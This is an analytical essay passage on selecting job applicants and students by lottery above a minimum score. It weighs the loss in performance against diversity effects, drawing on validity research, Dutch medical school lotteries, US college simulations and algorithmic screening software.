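Hiring 50 applicants at random would give zero in both columns. Compared with that, the employer gets 39 percent of the gain from ranking by holding a lottery among applicants above the average, and 14 percent by holding one among those above the lower cut-off. These percentages are the same at any validity, but the loss in performance grows with validity. With the cut-off at the average, the employer loses about a quarter of a standard deviation of performance at a validity of 0.2 and about half at 0.4.

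To put this loss in money, the employer needs to know how much workers' output varies. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) puts the standard deviation of workers' yearly output at 40 percent of salary or more, which is at least $16,000 in a job that pays $40,000. At a validity of 0.4, the lottery among above-average candidates would then cost about $8,100 per recruit per year, or $405,000 for all 50. At a validity of 0.2, it would cost half as much.

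The loss shrinks quickly when there are more posts. The lottery winners' mean score stays at 0.80 however many people the employer hires, but an employer who ranks has to go further down the list. With 300 posts, the ranking employer's recruits have a mean score of 1.16, and with 500 posts both methods hire the same people. Schmidt and Hunter say that employers typically hire between 30 and 70 percent of applicants, so 50 posts for 1,000 people is an unusually competitive case. Raising the minimum also reduces the loss. A draw among the top tenth of scorers would keep 85 percent of the gain from ranking, but it would exclude nine out of ten applicants, which is roughly what happened in Chicago.

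An employer that ranks also hires fewer bad recruits, meaning those who perform more than one standard deviation below what the average applicant would achieve. If performance also follows a normal curve and the validity is 0.4, about 8 percent of those hired by a lottery among applicants who scored above the average would be bad, compared with 2 or 3 percent under ranking and 16 percent if the employer hired at random from all applicants. With a validity of 0.2, the figures are 12 percent for the lottery and 8 percent for ranking.

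An employer would lose nothing by using a lottery if ability above the minimum made no difference to performance. *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings* calls this idea the "good-enough" hypothesis, as opposed to "more is better", and notes that earlier research was not sensitive enough to detect a levelling-off among the highest scorers. Justin Arneson, Paul Sackett and Adam Beatty therefore used four much larger data sets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*, one covered the SAT scores and first-year grades of more than 150,000 students at 110 colleges, and another covered the aptitude scores of more than 5,000 people whose work the US Army later evaluated. People with higher scores did better. The good-enough hypothesis may still hold for a firefighter's strength, but it apparently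 does not hold for general ability.

### How well employers can predict performance

Schmidt and Hunter's paper summarized 85 years of research on validity, and for two decades it was the standard source. In 2022 Sackett and three colleagues published much lower estimates, which Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set beside the older ones:

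| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (applicants do a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

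Much of the difference comes from a statistical correction. Researchers can only observe the performance of people who were hired. If they were hired for their test scores, those scores vary less than the applicants' scores did, which makes the correlation with performance smaller than it would be among all applicants. Height, for example, seems to matter less in basketball if you look only at professional players. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust the correlation upward, but the size of the adjustment depends on how much variation hiring removed. With the simplest formula, a correlation of 0.25 among staff becomes 0.35 if their scores vary 70 percent as much as applicants' scores, but only 0.28 if they vary 90 percent as much.

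Earlier researchers usually took the size of the correction for range restriction from studies that tested applicants and followed them after hiring, then applied it to every study. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested people already in the job, whose employers had almost never used that test to hire them. Sackett and colleagues argue that range restriction is usually small in such studies, and that it is better not to correct for it when its size is unknown.

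Other psychologists strongly disagree. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting studies of existing staff and denies that ability tests are much less valid than people had thought. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that the new estimates do not control for job complexity. That could matter a lot, since Schmidt and Hunter reported validities for ability tests ranging from 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. Sackett's group answered in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it favors correction when the necessary information exists, but that studies often don't report how employers originally chose the staff. The dispute was still going in September 2025, when *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues,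 2025) argued for keeping the tests.

Sackett's group makes the stronger case against applying one correction to every study, though its own rule probably leaves some estimates too low. Other evidence also points to figures well below 0.51. A 1989 review by the National Academies estimated that the US government's aptitude battery had an average validity of 0.30, with values between 0.20 and 0.40 for about 90 percent of jobs. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which puts the validity of ability tests at 0.23 after correction. One possible reason for the lower figure is that modern jobs involve more teamwork, for which ability may matter less.

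The 0.2 column of the first table therefore roughly describes an employer that ranks people on an unstructured interview, or on an ability test alone if the newest estimate is right. The 0.4 column roughly describes one that uses a structured interview or a job knowledge test. These are averages, though, and Sackett and colleagues expect the validity of structured interviews to fall between 0.18 and 0.66 in 80 percent of settings, so either column could describe an employer that has never checked how well its own interviews predict performance.

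The revision makes much less difference when employers combine methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a weighted combination of six common methods has a validity of 0.61, down from 0.66 on the old figures. At 0.61, with 50 posts for 1,000 applicants, people chosen by lottery from those scoring above average would perform, on average, more than three-quarters of a standard deviation worse than the top 50 scorers. The lower estimates therefore make the loss from a lottery look small mainly for employers who would otherwise rely on a single test or a casual interview.

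### Park rangers

In 1984, Schmidt, Mack and Hunter studied the hiring of entry-level rangers in the US National Park Service, which had used a written test of mental ability until the early 1980s and then switched to unstructured interviews. They asked what the Park Service would gain by going back to the test, either by ranking applicants or by hiring at random above a minimum score. Zeidner and Johnson describe the study in detail in *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (1989).

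The researchers asked 114 supervisors to put a dollar value on a year's work by an average ranger, a superior one (at the 85th percentile) and a poor one (at the 15th). The answers averaged about $13,500, $17,300 and $8,300, which implies a standard deviation of roughly $4,450. The researchers assumed a validity of 0.51 for the test and 0.14 for the interview, set the costs of the two as equal, and assumed that the Park Service would hire one applicant in ten. Their results for 80 new rangers who stay five years were:

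| Use of the test | Mean score of recruits | Gain over interviews | Increase in recruits' output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 1.76 | $1,158,000 | 13 percent |
| Minimum at the average, then random | 0.80 | $525,000 | 5.9 percent |
| Minimum one standard deviation below, then random | 0.29 | $190,000 | 2.1 percent |

The study applied the formula from the first table to supervisors' estimates of what rangers were worth. The Park Service did not hire rangers in these three ways and compare their work, so the study isn't independent evidence that the formula is right. It put the loss from a lottery among applicants who scored above average, compared with ranking on the same test, at about $2,200 per ranger per year. That loss falls to about $1,300 with the 2022 validity of 0.31, and to about $1,000 with a validity of 0.23.

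The study's figures also overstate the gain over interviews from using either minimum score. Its formula multiplies the difference in validity between test and interview by the mean test score of the recruits. When the minimum is at the average, this amounts to assuming that interviewers also choose at random from the better half of their applicants, although they could pick the best tenth. Interviewers who did so would get recruits about 0.14 × 1.76, or 0.25, standard deviations above the average. A lottery among applicants above the average would still do better, at 0.51 × 0.80, or 0.41. But a lottery above the lower minimum gives only 0.15, so the Park Service would have done better to keep its interviews than to use that lottery.

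What an employer loses therefore depends on how it would otherwise rank people. In the example of 50 posts and 1,000 applicants, an employer that ranks people by unstructured interview, with a validity of 0.19, would hire recruits about 0.39 standard deviations above average. If it switched to a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and drew lots among the top fifth, they would be about 0.59 above average. It would gain even more by ranking people on the structured interview, but a lottery need not leave it worse off than it is now.

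### Ranking on paper and in practice

The calculations so far assume that the top 50 applicants all accept. Colarelli, Roscoe and colleagues (2011), in *Administrative Assumptions in Top-Down Selection*, checked this against past admissions records from three graduate psychology programs and found that top applicants were less likely to accept an offer. They also tested whether the next-best applicants become unavailable while the top applicants decide, and found that waiting time made no difference.

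They then compared the applicants the programs had selected by ranking with applicants drawn at random from above each of five increasingly strict thresholds. At the higher thresholds, the random groups were as good as the ranked ones or better, depending on the measure of quality. This is the most favorable evidence for a lottery from the employer's point of view, but it supports only a lottery with a demanding minimum. It also covers only how good people looked as applicants, because those who never enrolled had no later performance to measure.

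Refusals alone are unlikely to cancel the advantage of ranking over a lottery with a modest minimum. Even in the extreme case where the 50 best applicants all refuse and the next 50 accept, the recruits have a mean score of 1.45, far above the 0.80 from a lottery among above-average applicants. A lottery among the top 100 would give a mean of 1.75 if everyone accepted, but the 50 best would presumably also refuse an employer who draws lots, so both employers would end up with the same 50 people.

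The effect is small under less extreme assumptions. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a guide to software for such calculations, gives an example in which an employer makes offers to the top fifth of applicants. Seventy percent accept, and stronger applicants are somewhat less likely to accept. The mean score falls from 1.40 among people who receive offers to 1.30 among those who accept.

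Employers also depart from their own rankings. Zeidner and Johnson describe a 1986 study by Burke and Frederick of a large manufacturer that chose sales managers through an assessment center, where trained assessors score candidates on simulated tasks. The company assessed 132 of its sales representatives and promoted 29. Strict ranking would have given the 29 a mean score of 1.29, but their actual mean was 0.87, hardly better than the 0.80 expected from a lottery among above-average candidates. Burke and Frederick estimated that the company gained only about $352,000 over four years compared with using its earlier interviews, while strict ranking would have gained it $576,000. Managers may have had good reasons to pass over high scorers, such as knowing how they had behaved in their current jobs. But if other employers are like this one, a lottery loses less compared with what employers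 actually do than the table suggests.

### What the employer saves on assessment

An employer that draws lots still has to check whether applicants meet the minimum, but it doesn't have to check all of them. It can put the 1,000 applicants in random order and assess them one by one until 50 have passed. If half of those assessed pass, it will need to assess about 100 people, whereas an employer that ranks has to assess all 1,000.

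Whether it is worth avoiding 900 assessments depends on their price. With a $20 online test, the employer saves $18,000, which ranking would recoup in less than three weeks in the $40,000 job with a validity of 0.4. The manufacturer's assessment center cost $2,000 per candidate. At that price, the saving would be $1.8 million, and ranking would take almost four and a half years to recoup it. Many recruits would have left by then.

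But hardly any employer would send 1,000 people through an assessment center, because a cheap test can cut the list first. In another example from the simulation guide, 500 people apply for 100 posts. Giving everyone every assessment costs $500,000 and produces recruits 0.59 standard deviations above average. Giving everyone the cheap assessments and interviewing only the best quarter costs $162,500 and produces recruits 0.57 standard deviations above average. Since staged ranking loses so little, saving money on assessment is a good argument for a lottery only when even the cheap first stage predicts very little, or when the employer has too few vacancies to justify building a proper test.

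### Jobs where the loss is small or large

Workers differ more in some jobs than in others. According to Schmidt and Hunter, the standard deviation of output is 19 percent of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32 percent in skilled jobs, and 48 percent in managerial and professional ones. Combining these figures with the earlier calculation gives the output that an employer loses per recruit, as a percentage of average output, when it replaces ranking with a lottery above the average:

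| Type of job | 50 posts, validity 0.4 | 50 posts, validity 0.2 | 300 posts, validity 0.4 | 300 posts, validity 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unskilled and semi-skilled | 10 percent | 5 percent | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| Skilled | 16 percent | 8 percent | 5 percent | 2 percent |
| Managerial and professional | 24 percent | 12 percent | 7 percent | 3 percent |

These figures all assume 1,000 applicants. They are rough because most validity studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, while the output figures come from jobs where someone could count what each worker produced. A test that predicts ratings well may predict output less well, and the output of much professional work is hard to count.

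A warehouse hiring 300 of 1,000 applicants would lose little by drawing lots, especially if most recruits leave within a year. A hospital choosing one surgeon from 40 candidates could lose a great deal, and its patients would bear much of the loss. Validities also tend to be lower for simple jobs, which widens the contrast. With Schmidt and Hunter's validities for ability tests, and 50 posts for 1,000 people, an employer using a lottery among above-average scorers would lose between 5 and 6 percent of output in completely unskilled work and 35 percent in professional and managerial work. Both figures would be lower with the newer validities.

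The loss is harder to judge when the employer trains its recruits. Work samples and job knowledge tests are among the better predictors, but they are of no use with people who have not yet learned the job, so the employer often has less to rank trainees on. But Sackett and colleagues note that ability tests have long been very strong predictors of how well people learn, and they consider these tests the best available method where training is long and expensive. An employer therefore loses less by using a lottery for a job that takes a week to learn than for one that takes two years.

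The employer's loss is also larger than society's. A strong applicant who loses the draw will usually work for another employer, who gets the benefit. Total output falls only if people end up in jobs where their abilities make less difference. These mismatches can add up across many employers. Zeidner and Johnson cite an estimate by Hunter and Schmidt that assigning people to jobs by ability, rather than by the methods employers then used, would have raised American output by $43 billion to $54 billion a year.

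The law firm, with 60 certified applicants for three posts, is one of the employers that would lose a lot by not ranking. The winners of its draw will on average be as good as the average certified applicant, while the three highest scorers would be about two standard deviations better on the test. If the firm would otherwise have ranked people by unstructured interview, it loses about 12 percent of a paralegal's output by using the lottery, based on the figure for skilled jobs. If it would have used a good structured interview, it loses about 27 percent. Drawing among the best 15 interviewees instead of all 60 would recover more than half of that loss, but would leave the other 45 certified applicants with no chance.

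## Which groups gain from a lottery above a minimum

On average, the winners of an equal draw have the same group make-up as the people who passed the minimum, so the ratio of two groups' selection rates equals the ratio of their pass rates. A group gains from a lottery if this ratio is better for it than the ratio under ranking. Whether it gains depends on how its scores are distributed and where the employer sets the minimum.

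### Two groups half a standard deviation apart

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B take a test for 66 posts. Scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the employer hires the top 66 scorers, the cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above group A's average, and 5 percent of group A reach it. The same cutoff is 2.145 standard deviations above group B's average, and only 1.6 percent of group B reach it.

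| How the employer fills 66 posts | A who pass | B who pass | A hired | B hired | Selection-rate ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 50 | 16 | 50 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Lottery above A's average | 500 | 309 | 41 | 25 | 0.62 |
| Lottery above one standard deviation below A's average | 841 | 691 | 36 | 30 | 0.82 |

The ratio improves as the minimum falls because a normal curve thins out quickly at the top, so a modest difference in averages makes a large difference in how many people pass a high minimum. To reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, the employer would need a minimum that about 81 percent of group A and 65 percent of group B could pass. If the averages were one standard deviation apart, the same three cut-offs would give ratios of 0.08, 0.32 and 0.59.

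Group B gains overall, but its strongest members lose. Ranking would hire the top 16 for certain, whereas a lottery with the minimum set at group A's average gives each of them an 8 percent chance, so only one or two would get a job. Almost all of group B's 25 posts would go to people whom ranking would have rejected.

These are averages, and the results of a small draw can differ widely from them. If 15 of the law firm's 60 certified paralegals went to night school and the firm draws three names, it has a 41 percent chance of picking none of the 15.

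### Grofman and Merrill's model

*Anticipating Likely Consequences of Lottery-Based Affirmative Action* (Grofman and Merrill, 2004) compares three rules for filling a fixed number of places. Ranking applies one cut-off to everyone. Race-norming applies a separate cut-off to each group, so that the same share of each gets in. (In 1991, Congress banned American employers from adjusting test scores by race.) The lottery uses race-norming's cut-off for the lower-scoring group as the minimum for everyone, then draws among those who pass.

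The rules were tested on the verbal SAT scores of 1997, assuming places for 10 percent of the test-takers. White test-takers averaged 526 and Black test-takers 434, with a standard deviation of 101 in both groups.

| Rule | Cut-off | Black selection rate divided by white rate | Average score of those selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 623 | 0.18 | 674 |
| Race-norming | 655 for white, 563 for Black test-takers | 1.00 | 657 |
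| Lottery | 563 | 0.28 | 627 |

The lottery lowers the average score by 47 points, compared with 17 for race-norming, and still leaves white test-takers 3.6 times as likely to get a place, a gap that race-norming removes. The lottery does worse because a cut-off of 563 lets in some more Black test-takers but a much larger number of white ones who scored between 563 and 623. Grofman and Merrill therefore concluded that the likely results of such lotteries are "not nearly as attractive as they might first appear to reformers".

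Much of this pessimism comes from their choice of 563 as the minimum, a score that only 10 percent of Black test-takers reach and that is far higher than many jobs would need. With a minimum of 434, half of the Black test-takers and 82 percent of the white ones would pass, for a ratio of 0.61. With a minimum of 333, the ratio would be 0.87. Each lower minimum would also lower the winners' average score, so Grofman and Merrill are right that reformers must choose between a high standard and a large gain in diversity. But that choice is easier than their example suggests for an employer whose work requires only a modest score.

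Their model also covers groups whose scores are spread differently. If group 1 has average a₁ and standard deviation s₁, and group 2 has a₂ and s₂, both groups pass at the same rate when the cut-off is

T = (a₂s₁ − a₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Suppose group 1 has an average of 0 and a spread of 1.5, while group 2 has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The formula gives a cut-off of 0.75, which 31 percent of each group reach. At a cut-off of 1.5, 16 percent of group 1 pass, compared with 2 percent of group 2. At 0, 50 percent of group 1 pass, compared with 84 percent of group 2. An employer who switched from ranking with a cut-off of 1.5 to a lottery among everyone above 0 would therefore hurt group 1, the group with the lower average.

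A weaker version of this pattern appears in real data. Grofman and Merrill looked at first-year grades at an American public university, where biology students and students with no declared major had almost the same average, but the biology students' grades varied more. Biology students were about twice as likely as undeclared students to have a grade average above 3.8. By the same figures, 83 percent of biology students would meet a minimum of 2.0, compared with 88 percent of undeclared students. Grofman and Merrill note that differences between the sexes on tests are often partly differences in spread, so a lottery will not necessarily help the sex with the lower average.

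### A fire department that drew lots

FireRescue1's *Putting the method to the test* describes an American fire department that switched from ranking applicants to choosing them by lottery. Michael Cunningham, a fire officer with a doctorate in organizational psychology, designed the new method and wrote the article. Minorities made up close to half of the department's applicants and 45 percent of the people it served, but only about 17 percent of its firefighters.

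Applicants had to pass a written exam and a physical test. The department then ranked them by exam score and worked down the list, putting people through background checks, a medical exam, a polygraph test and interviews until it had a class of 20 to 25 recruits. About a third of the top scorers were from minorities, but many of these minority applicants ranked near the bottom of the top scorers, so the department got to them late. It tried a different exam, which produced much the same pattern of scores.

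Cunningham tested a random draw on 534 past candidates and then used it in a live round with 428 eligible candidates, 52 percent of them from minorities. The 100 highest scorers included 26 minority candidates, while the 100 drawn at random included 49. Selecting at random instead of by score raises the ratio of the minority selection rate to the non-minority rate from 0.32 to 0.88. The 49 minority candidates are within the range of 43 to 61 that a fair draw of 100 from this pool would produce about 95 percent of the time.

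The department hired 22 people after the remaining checks. Cunningham puts the minority share of the class at 45 percent, but his breakdown lists five African American men, three Hispanic men and one Asian man, which is nine of 22, or 41 percent. The share reaches 45 percent only if the one white woman is counted. Both figures are well above what ranking would probably have produced. If minority candidates among the top 100 had passed the later checks at the same rate as everyone else, they would have filled about six of the 22 places.

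The draw worked so well here because the minimum barely changed the share of minorities in the pool. They made up about half of the applicants and about half of those who passed, so nearly all of the difference between the groups was in scores above the pass mark, which the draw ignores. Chicago's firefighter lottery had the opposite result because its cut-off of 89 removed most Black candidates before the draw.

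This is one class in one department, and Cunningham gives no figures on how the recruits performed. He asks whether someone who scores 90 will be a better firefighter over a career than someone who scores 88. The difference is probably small, but the draw also gives someone who scores 90 the same chance as someone who barely passes, and that larger gap in scores could matter. The class had only one woman. If few women were among the 428, a random draw could not have selected many.

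### American colleges

The largest simulation of a lottery above a minimum, by Baker and Bastedo, is much less encouraging. They used a national sample of Americans who were in ninth grade in 2009 to compare those who went to selective colleges with those who would have qualified for a national lottery. They set the minimum at various SAT scores and grade averages, based on what students at moderately selective colleges had achieved, and simulated 1,000 draws for each minimum. The percentages below are for the students who enrolled and for those who would have qualified.

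| | Black | Latino | Men | Family income up to $75,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled at moderately or highly selective colleges | 6 | 13 | 47 | 36 |
| Enrolled at highly selective colleges | 5 | 17 | 56 | 32 |
| Minimum SAT score of 1040 (25th percentile) | 5 | 11 | 51 | 44 |
| Minimum SAT score at the 50th percentile | 4 | 9 | 55 | 38 |
| Minimum grades at the 50th percentile | 4 | 11 | 38 | 41 |
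| Both minimums at the 50th percentile | 1 | 9 | 48 | 34 |

On average, a moderate SAT minimum changes the Black and Latino shares slightly, but requiring both high grades and a high score leaves almost no Black students. Individual draws vary, and some simulated classes were only 1 to 4 percent Black or Latino when the minimum included a test score. A minimum based on grades alone mainly reduces the number of men, because women get better grades.

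Baker and Bastedo also warn that low-income students would lose places. Their figures support this for students from families earning up to $35,000, at least compared with highly selective colleges, where they made up 16 percent of students. But students from families earning up to $75,000 make up a larger share of three of the four pools in the table than they did at either group of colleges. In the pool with both minimums, their share is 34 percent, slightly below the 36 percent at moderately or highly selective colleges. The economists Anthony Carnevale and Stephen Rose had earlier simulated a lottery with a minimum SAT score of 900, and they also found more students from poorer families but no more students of color. A lottery can therefore help people on modest incomes without helping the racial groups that reformers often have in mind. When Baker and Bastedo ran separate draws for each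 income group, the classes became more mixed by income, but the Black and Latino shares still did not rise.

Many colleges still considered race in 2013, a practice that the Supreme Court ended in 2023. The lottery would look better compared with strict ranking on test scores, because ranking works like a very high minimum. In her own study, described in *The Case Against Admissions Lotteries*, Rebecca Zwick found a modest gain in students from underrepresented ethnic groups when the minimum was moderate. When she limited the draw to people with scores in the top 10 percent, those groups made up 2.5 percent of the class, and 6.6 percent of students came from the poorer half of society.

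A columnist for Inside Higher Ed who has long favored lotteries replied to Baker and Bastedo by asking whether the flaw is in the lottery or in the assumptions about who qualifies for it. The columnist's point is mathematically sound, since a fair draw cannot, on average, make a pool less diverse. But nearly everyone who recommends a college lottery also wants a minimum, usually a test score, so a defense of the proposal has to account for the minimum's effect on diversity.

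### Dutch medical schools

The Netherlands used lotteries to admit medical students for about four decades. In 1976 it capped the number of places and allocated them by a weighted lottery that gave applicants with better school grades better odds. After a student with an average of 9.6 out of 10 lost the draw three times in a row, the government decided in 1999 to automatically admit everyone with an average above 8. From 2000 the medical schools could choose some of their students using entrance exams and motivation letters, and from 2017 the law banned the lotteries.

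The old draws provide unusually good evidence because chance decided who got in among applicants with similar grades, so researchers can estimate how the rejected ones would have done. *The Costs of Affirmative Action* (Scheer, Hekkelman and Kattenberg, 2024) used records from 2000 to 2004 to simulate several ways of choosing 3,000 students from 5,000 applicants. About a fifth of the applicants had a migration background, meaning that the applicant or a parent was born abroad.

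| Method | Students with a migration background | Students who graduate within six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal lottery | 20.2 percent | 55.7 percent |
| Weighted lottery | 19.1 percent | 58.7 percent |
| Ranking by school grades | 17.5 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Ranking by grades, age, sex, migration background and parents' income | 11.7 percent | 65.0 percent |
| The same ranking, with 20 percent of places for students with a migration background | 20.0 percent | 64.4 percent |

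Compared with ranking by grades, an equal lottery raises the share of students with a migration background by 2.7 percentage points and lowers the graduation rate by 8.2 points, which means almost 250 fewer graduates a year. Reserving places achieves the same diversity as the lottery with a much smaller drop in the graduation rate. Grofman and Merrill predicted this pattern for test scores, and here it appears in real outcomes. But reserving places is often illegal. When Delft University of Technology announced that it would hold 30 percent of its aerospace engineering places for women, the Dutch education authority stopped the plan.

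Scheer and colleagues measured graduation within six years, the normal length of the course, so the lottery's lower figure reflects many students who took longer as well as those who failed. Suurmond, Blok and colleagues (2026), in *Van toelating tot afstuderen in een geneeskundeopleiding*, followed medical students who started at the University of Amsterdam between 2014 and 2021. Only about half finished the three-year bachelor's stage on time, but 94 percent finished it within five years. *Effects of medical school selection on student motivation*, a report on a PhD thesis, concludes that selection brings only small gains over a lottery and that few medical students drop out under either. The thesis studied the selection procedures that Dutch schools used, which may predict success less well than a ranking by grades.

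The evidence on diversity conflicts. In *Selection for health professions education leads to increased inequality of opportunity* (2022), Mulder, Wouters and colleagues followed more than 600,000 Dutch people who were 16 in 2008, 2012 or 2015. Most health students in the 2008 group got their places through a weighted lottery or a mix of lottery and selection, while all those in the 2015 group got theirs through selection. In the 2015 group, applicants whose families came from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname or the Dutch Caribbean had 0.72 times the odds of admission of other Dutch applicants. If the other applicants had a 50 percent chance of admission, these applicants would have a 42 percent chance. Applicants with a parent in a health profession had 1.27 times the odds of those without one. Neither difference was significant in the 2008 group. Applicants from the wealthiest tenth of households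 had nearly the same advantage in both groups.

More recent figures look better for selection. Suurmond and colleagues found that the share of Amsterdam's new medical students with a non-Western migration background rose from about 14 percent in 2014 to about 25 percent from 2019, although the lottery ended during those years. *The winding pathway to medical school* (2026) found that the mix of backgrounds in Dutch medical schools mostly matches that of the population and that the schools' own admission procedures do not seem to keep diverse candidates out. Mulder and colleagues probably reached a different result partly because they counted only people who were in a health course by 19. Nearly all of those people had come straight from the academic track at school, while many minority students take a longer route. The Amsterdam figures cover only one city and don't show how diverse its classes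 would have been under a lottery.

The Amsterdam students with a non-Western background more often fell behind in the first year, but they finished the bachelor's stage at about the same rate as other students. Men with no migration background were the group with the most dropouts. At the master's stage, students without a migration background were more likely to graduate.

Dutch universities have been allowed to admit students by lottery again since September 2023, with or without selection criteria, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The University of Groningen then made an unweighted draw its standard method for courses with limited places, to make opportunities as equal as possible, according to its *Kaders voor toelating tot numerus fixusopleidingen* (2023). By June 2026, three medical schools had switched entirely to lotteries and five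 were still selecting, according to *Indirecte discriminatie?* (2026) in Advalvas, the newspaper of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The new lotteries began with the 2024 intake, so nobody will know for several years how many of the students they admit become doctors.

Mulder and colleagues criticize selection but do not expect the lotteries to solve the problem. A lottery among applicants cannot correct imbalances in who applies. Dutch schools sort children into tracks at about 12, which reduces diversity far more than medical schools' choice among applicants does. Men make up about half of the pupils who could apply for health courses but less than a third of those who do.

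### From admissions to hiring

The pass-rate calculation works the same way for jobs as for college places, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the share of applicants an employer hires. Dutch medical schools had places for 60 percent of their applicants. In the example of two groups half a standard deviation apart, an employer who hired 60 percent of applicants by ranking would have a selection-rate ratio of about 0.72, and a lottery with the lower minimum would raise it only to 0.82. With 66 posts for 2,000 people, the same lottery would raise the ratio from 0.32 to 0.82. The Dutch results therefore probably understate how much a lottery would change the make-up of recruits where jobs are scarce. They also understate the loss in performance, which is larger where jobs are scarce.

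A lottery's effect on each group also depends on what the employer measures. Niessen and Kiers, writing about the new Dutch lotteries, point out that the methods that best predict students' grades and progress also show the largest differences between social and cultural groups. *Selection tools and student diversity in health professions education* describes research at one Dutch school in which applicants from minorities and poorer families scored lower on academic criteria but not on others. Suppose two groups do equally well in a firm's interviews, but one averages half a standard deviation lower on a written test. If the firm ranks people by interview, it hires both groups at the same rate. If it switched to a lottery among those who passed the written test, with the pass mark at the higher group's average, the ratio of their hiring rates would fall from 1 to 0.62. Colleges that weigh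 many things besides test scores are in a similar position, which helps explain why a lottery looks so bad for diversity in Baker and Bastedo's simulation but so good in Cunningham's fire department.

Unlike the simulated colleges, employers can base the minimum on the job. Baker and Bastedo set the colleges' minimum by what existing students had achieved, much as a firm might copy the credentials of its current staff. The law firm could replace its certificate requirement with a short drafting test, so that people who had learned to draft as legal secretaries could enter the draw. Whether that would bring in more people from poorer families depends on who can pass the test without taking the certificate course. The firm could find out by trying the test on a round of applicants before changing its rules.

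## Lotteries when an algorithm scores the candidates

A law firm can mark sixty drafting tests by hand, but many employers have far too many applicants for that. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers employers that received an average of 2,404 applications per position, and reports that more than 90 percent of American employers use software to screen or rank applicants. Companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a Stanford HAI article by the same researchers.

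When software screens candidates, its cut-off score is in effect the minimum qualification. Many employers buy this software from the same few vendors, so one vendor's scores can determine who gets past the first stage at many workplaces.

### From an application to a score

The vendor in the study, pymetrics, assesses people by how they play online games. From December 2018 to December 2022, the process went roughly like this:

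1. An employer chose at least 50 of its current staff in a role as examples of the people it wanted.
2. pymetrics trained a model to tell how these employees played from how random people in its database played.
3. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, which measured traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks.
4. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1.
5. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 and did not recommend the rest.

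On average, the software did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because a recruiter with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at them.

Applicants pass the 0.5 cut-off if the model classifies their play as more like that of current staff than that of a random person. This doesn't establish whether they can do the work, and someone who would be good at the job but plays the games differently could fail.

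### Ten applications

Suppose 100 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer interviews 20 of them. If all ten rank applicants by the same vendor's score, the same 20 people get ten interviews each and the other 80 get none. If each employer instead holds its own lottery with equal odds, every applicant has a 20 percent chance of an interview at each employer. The chance of losing all ten draws is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so about 89 people get at least one interview.

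Systemic rejection occurs when every employer a person applies to rejects them. In the example, lotteries reduce the number of people this happens to from 80 to about 11, while the number of interviews stays at 200. Lotteries would make less difference to final job offers, because each person can take only one job. If each employer had two posts, 80 people would end up without a job under either system. But under ranking, those with the lowest scores would also be rejected the next time they applied.

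Not every employer has to take part. If one of the ten holds a lottery and the others rank, someone with a low score has a 20 percent chance of an interview instead of no chance. If five hold lotteries, the chance of at least one interview is 67 percent. The draws must be independent, though. If the vendor gave each applicant one random number and sent it to all ten employers, the same people would again be rejected by every employer.

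But if all ten employers use the vendor's cut-off as their minimum, they will all reject an applicant who falls below it, even if each employer draws lots among those who meet it.

### 3.4 million applicants and one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of almost 4.2 million applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Because each applicant had a single ID, the researchers could see how the software rated the same person for different employers.

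They looked first at race. The vendor's own researchers had pooled all the applications and found no disparity large enough to matter under the four-fifths rule. The new study got the same result from pooled figures: the software recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people and 52.5 percent of those from Black people, a selection-rate ratio of 0.90. But the rule is meant for individual jobs. If software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the pooled rates could still be equal. Taking each position separately gives a different picture:

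| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9 percent | 14.7 percent |
| Share of the group's applicants who tried for at least one of them | 30.7 percent | 18.5 percent |
| Extra recommendations if the software had treated the group like the most successful one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

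(The second row shows shares of applications, although Stanford HAI calls them shares of applicants.) These figures are fairly conservative, because a position counts only if the ratio was below 0.8, the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing hundreds of positions, and at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Only about 40 percent of all applicants gave this information. The disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let auditors merge data from several employers, which could hide disparities like these.

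The study doesn't show that the software is more biased than human recruiters, because nobody knows whom these employers would have picked without it. Stanford HAI nevertheless says that such tools "increase racial bias".

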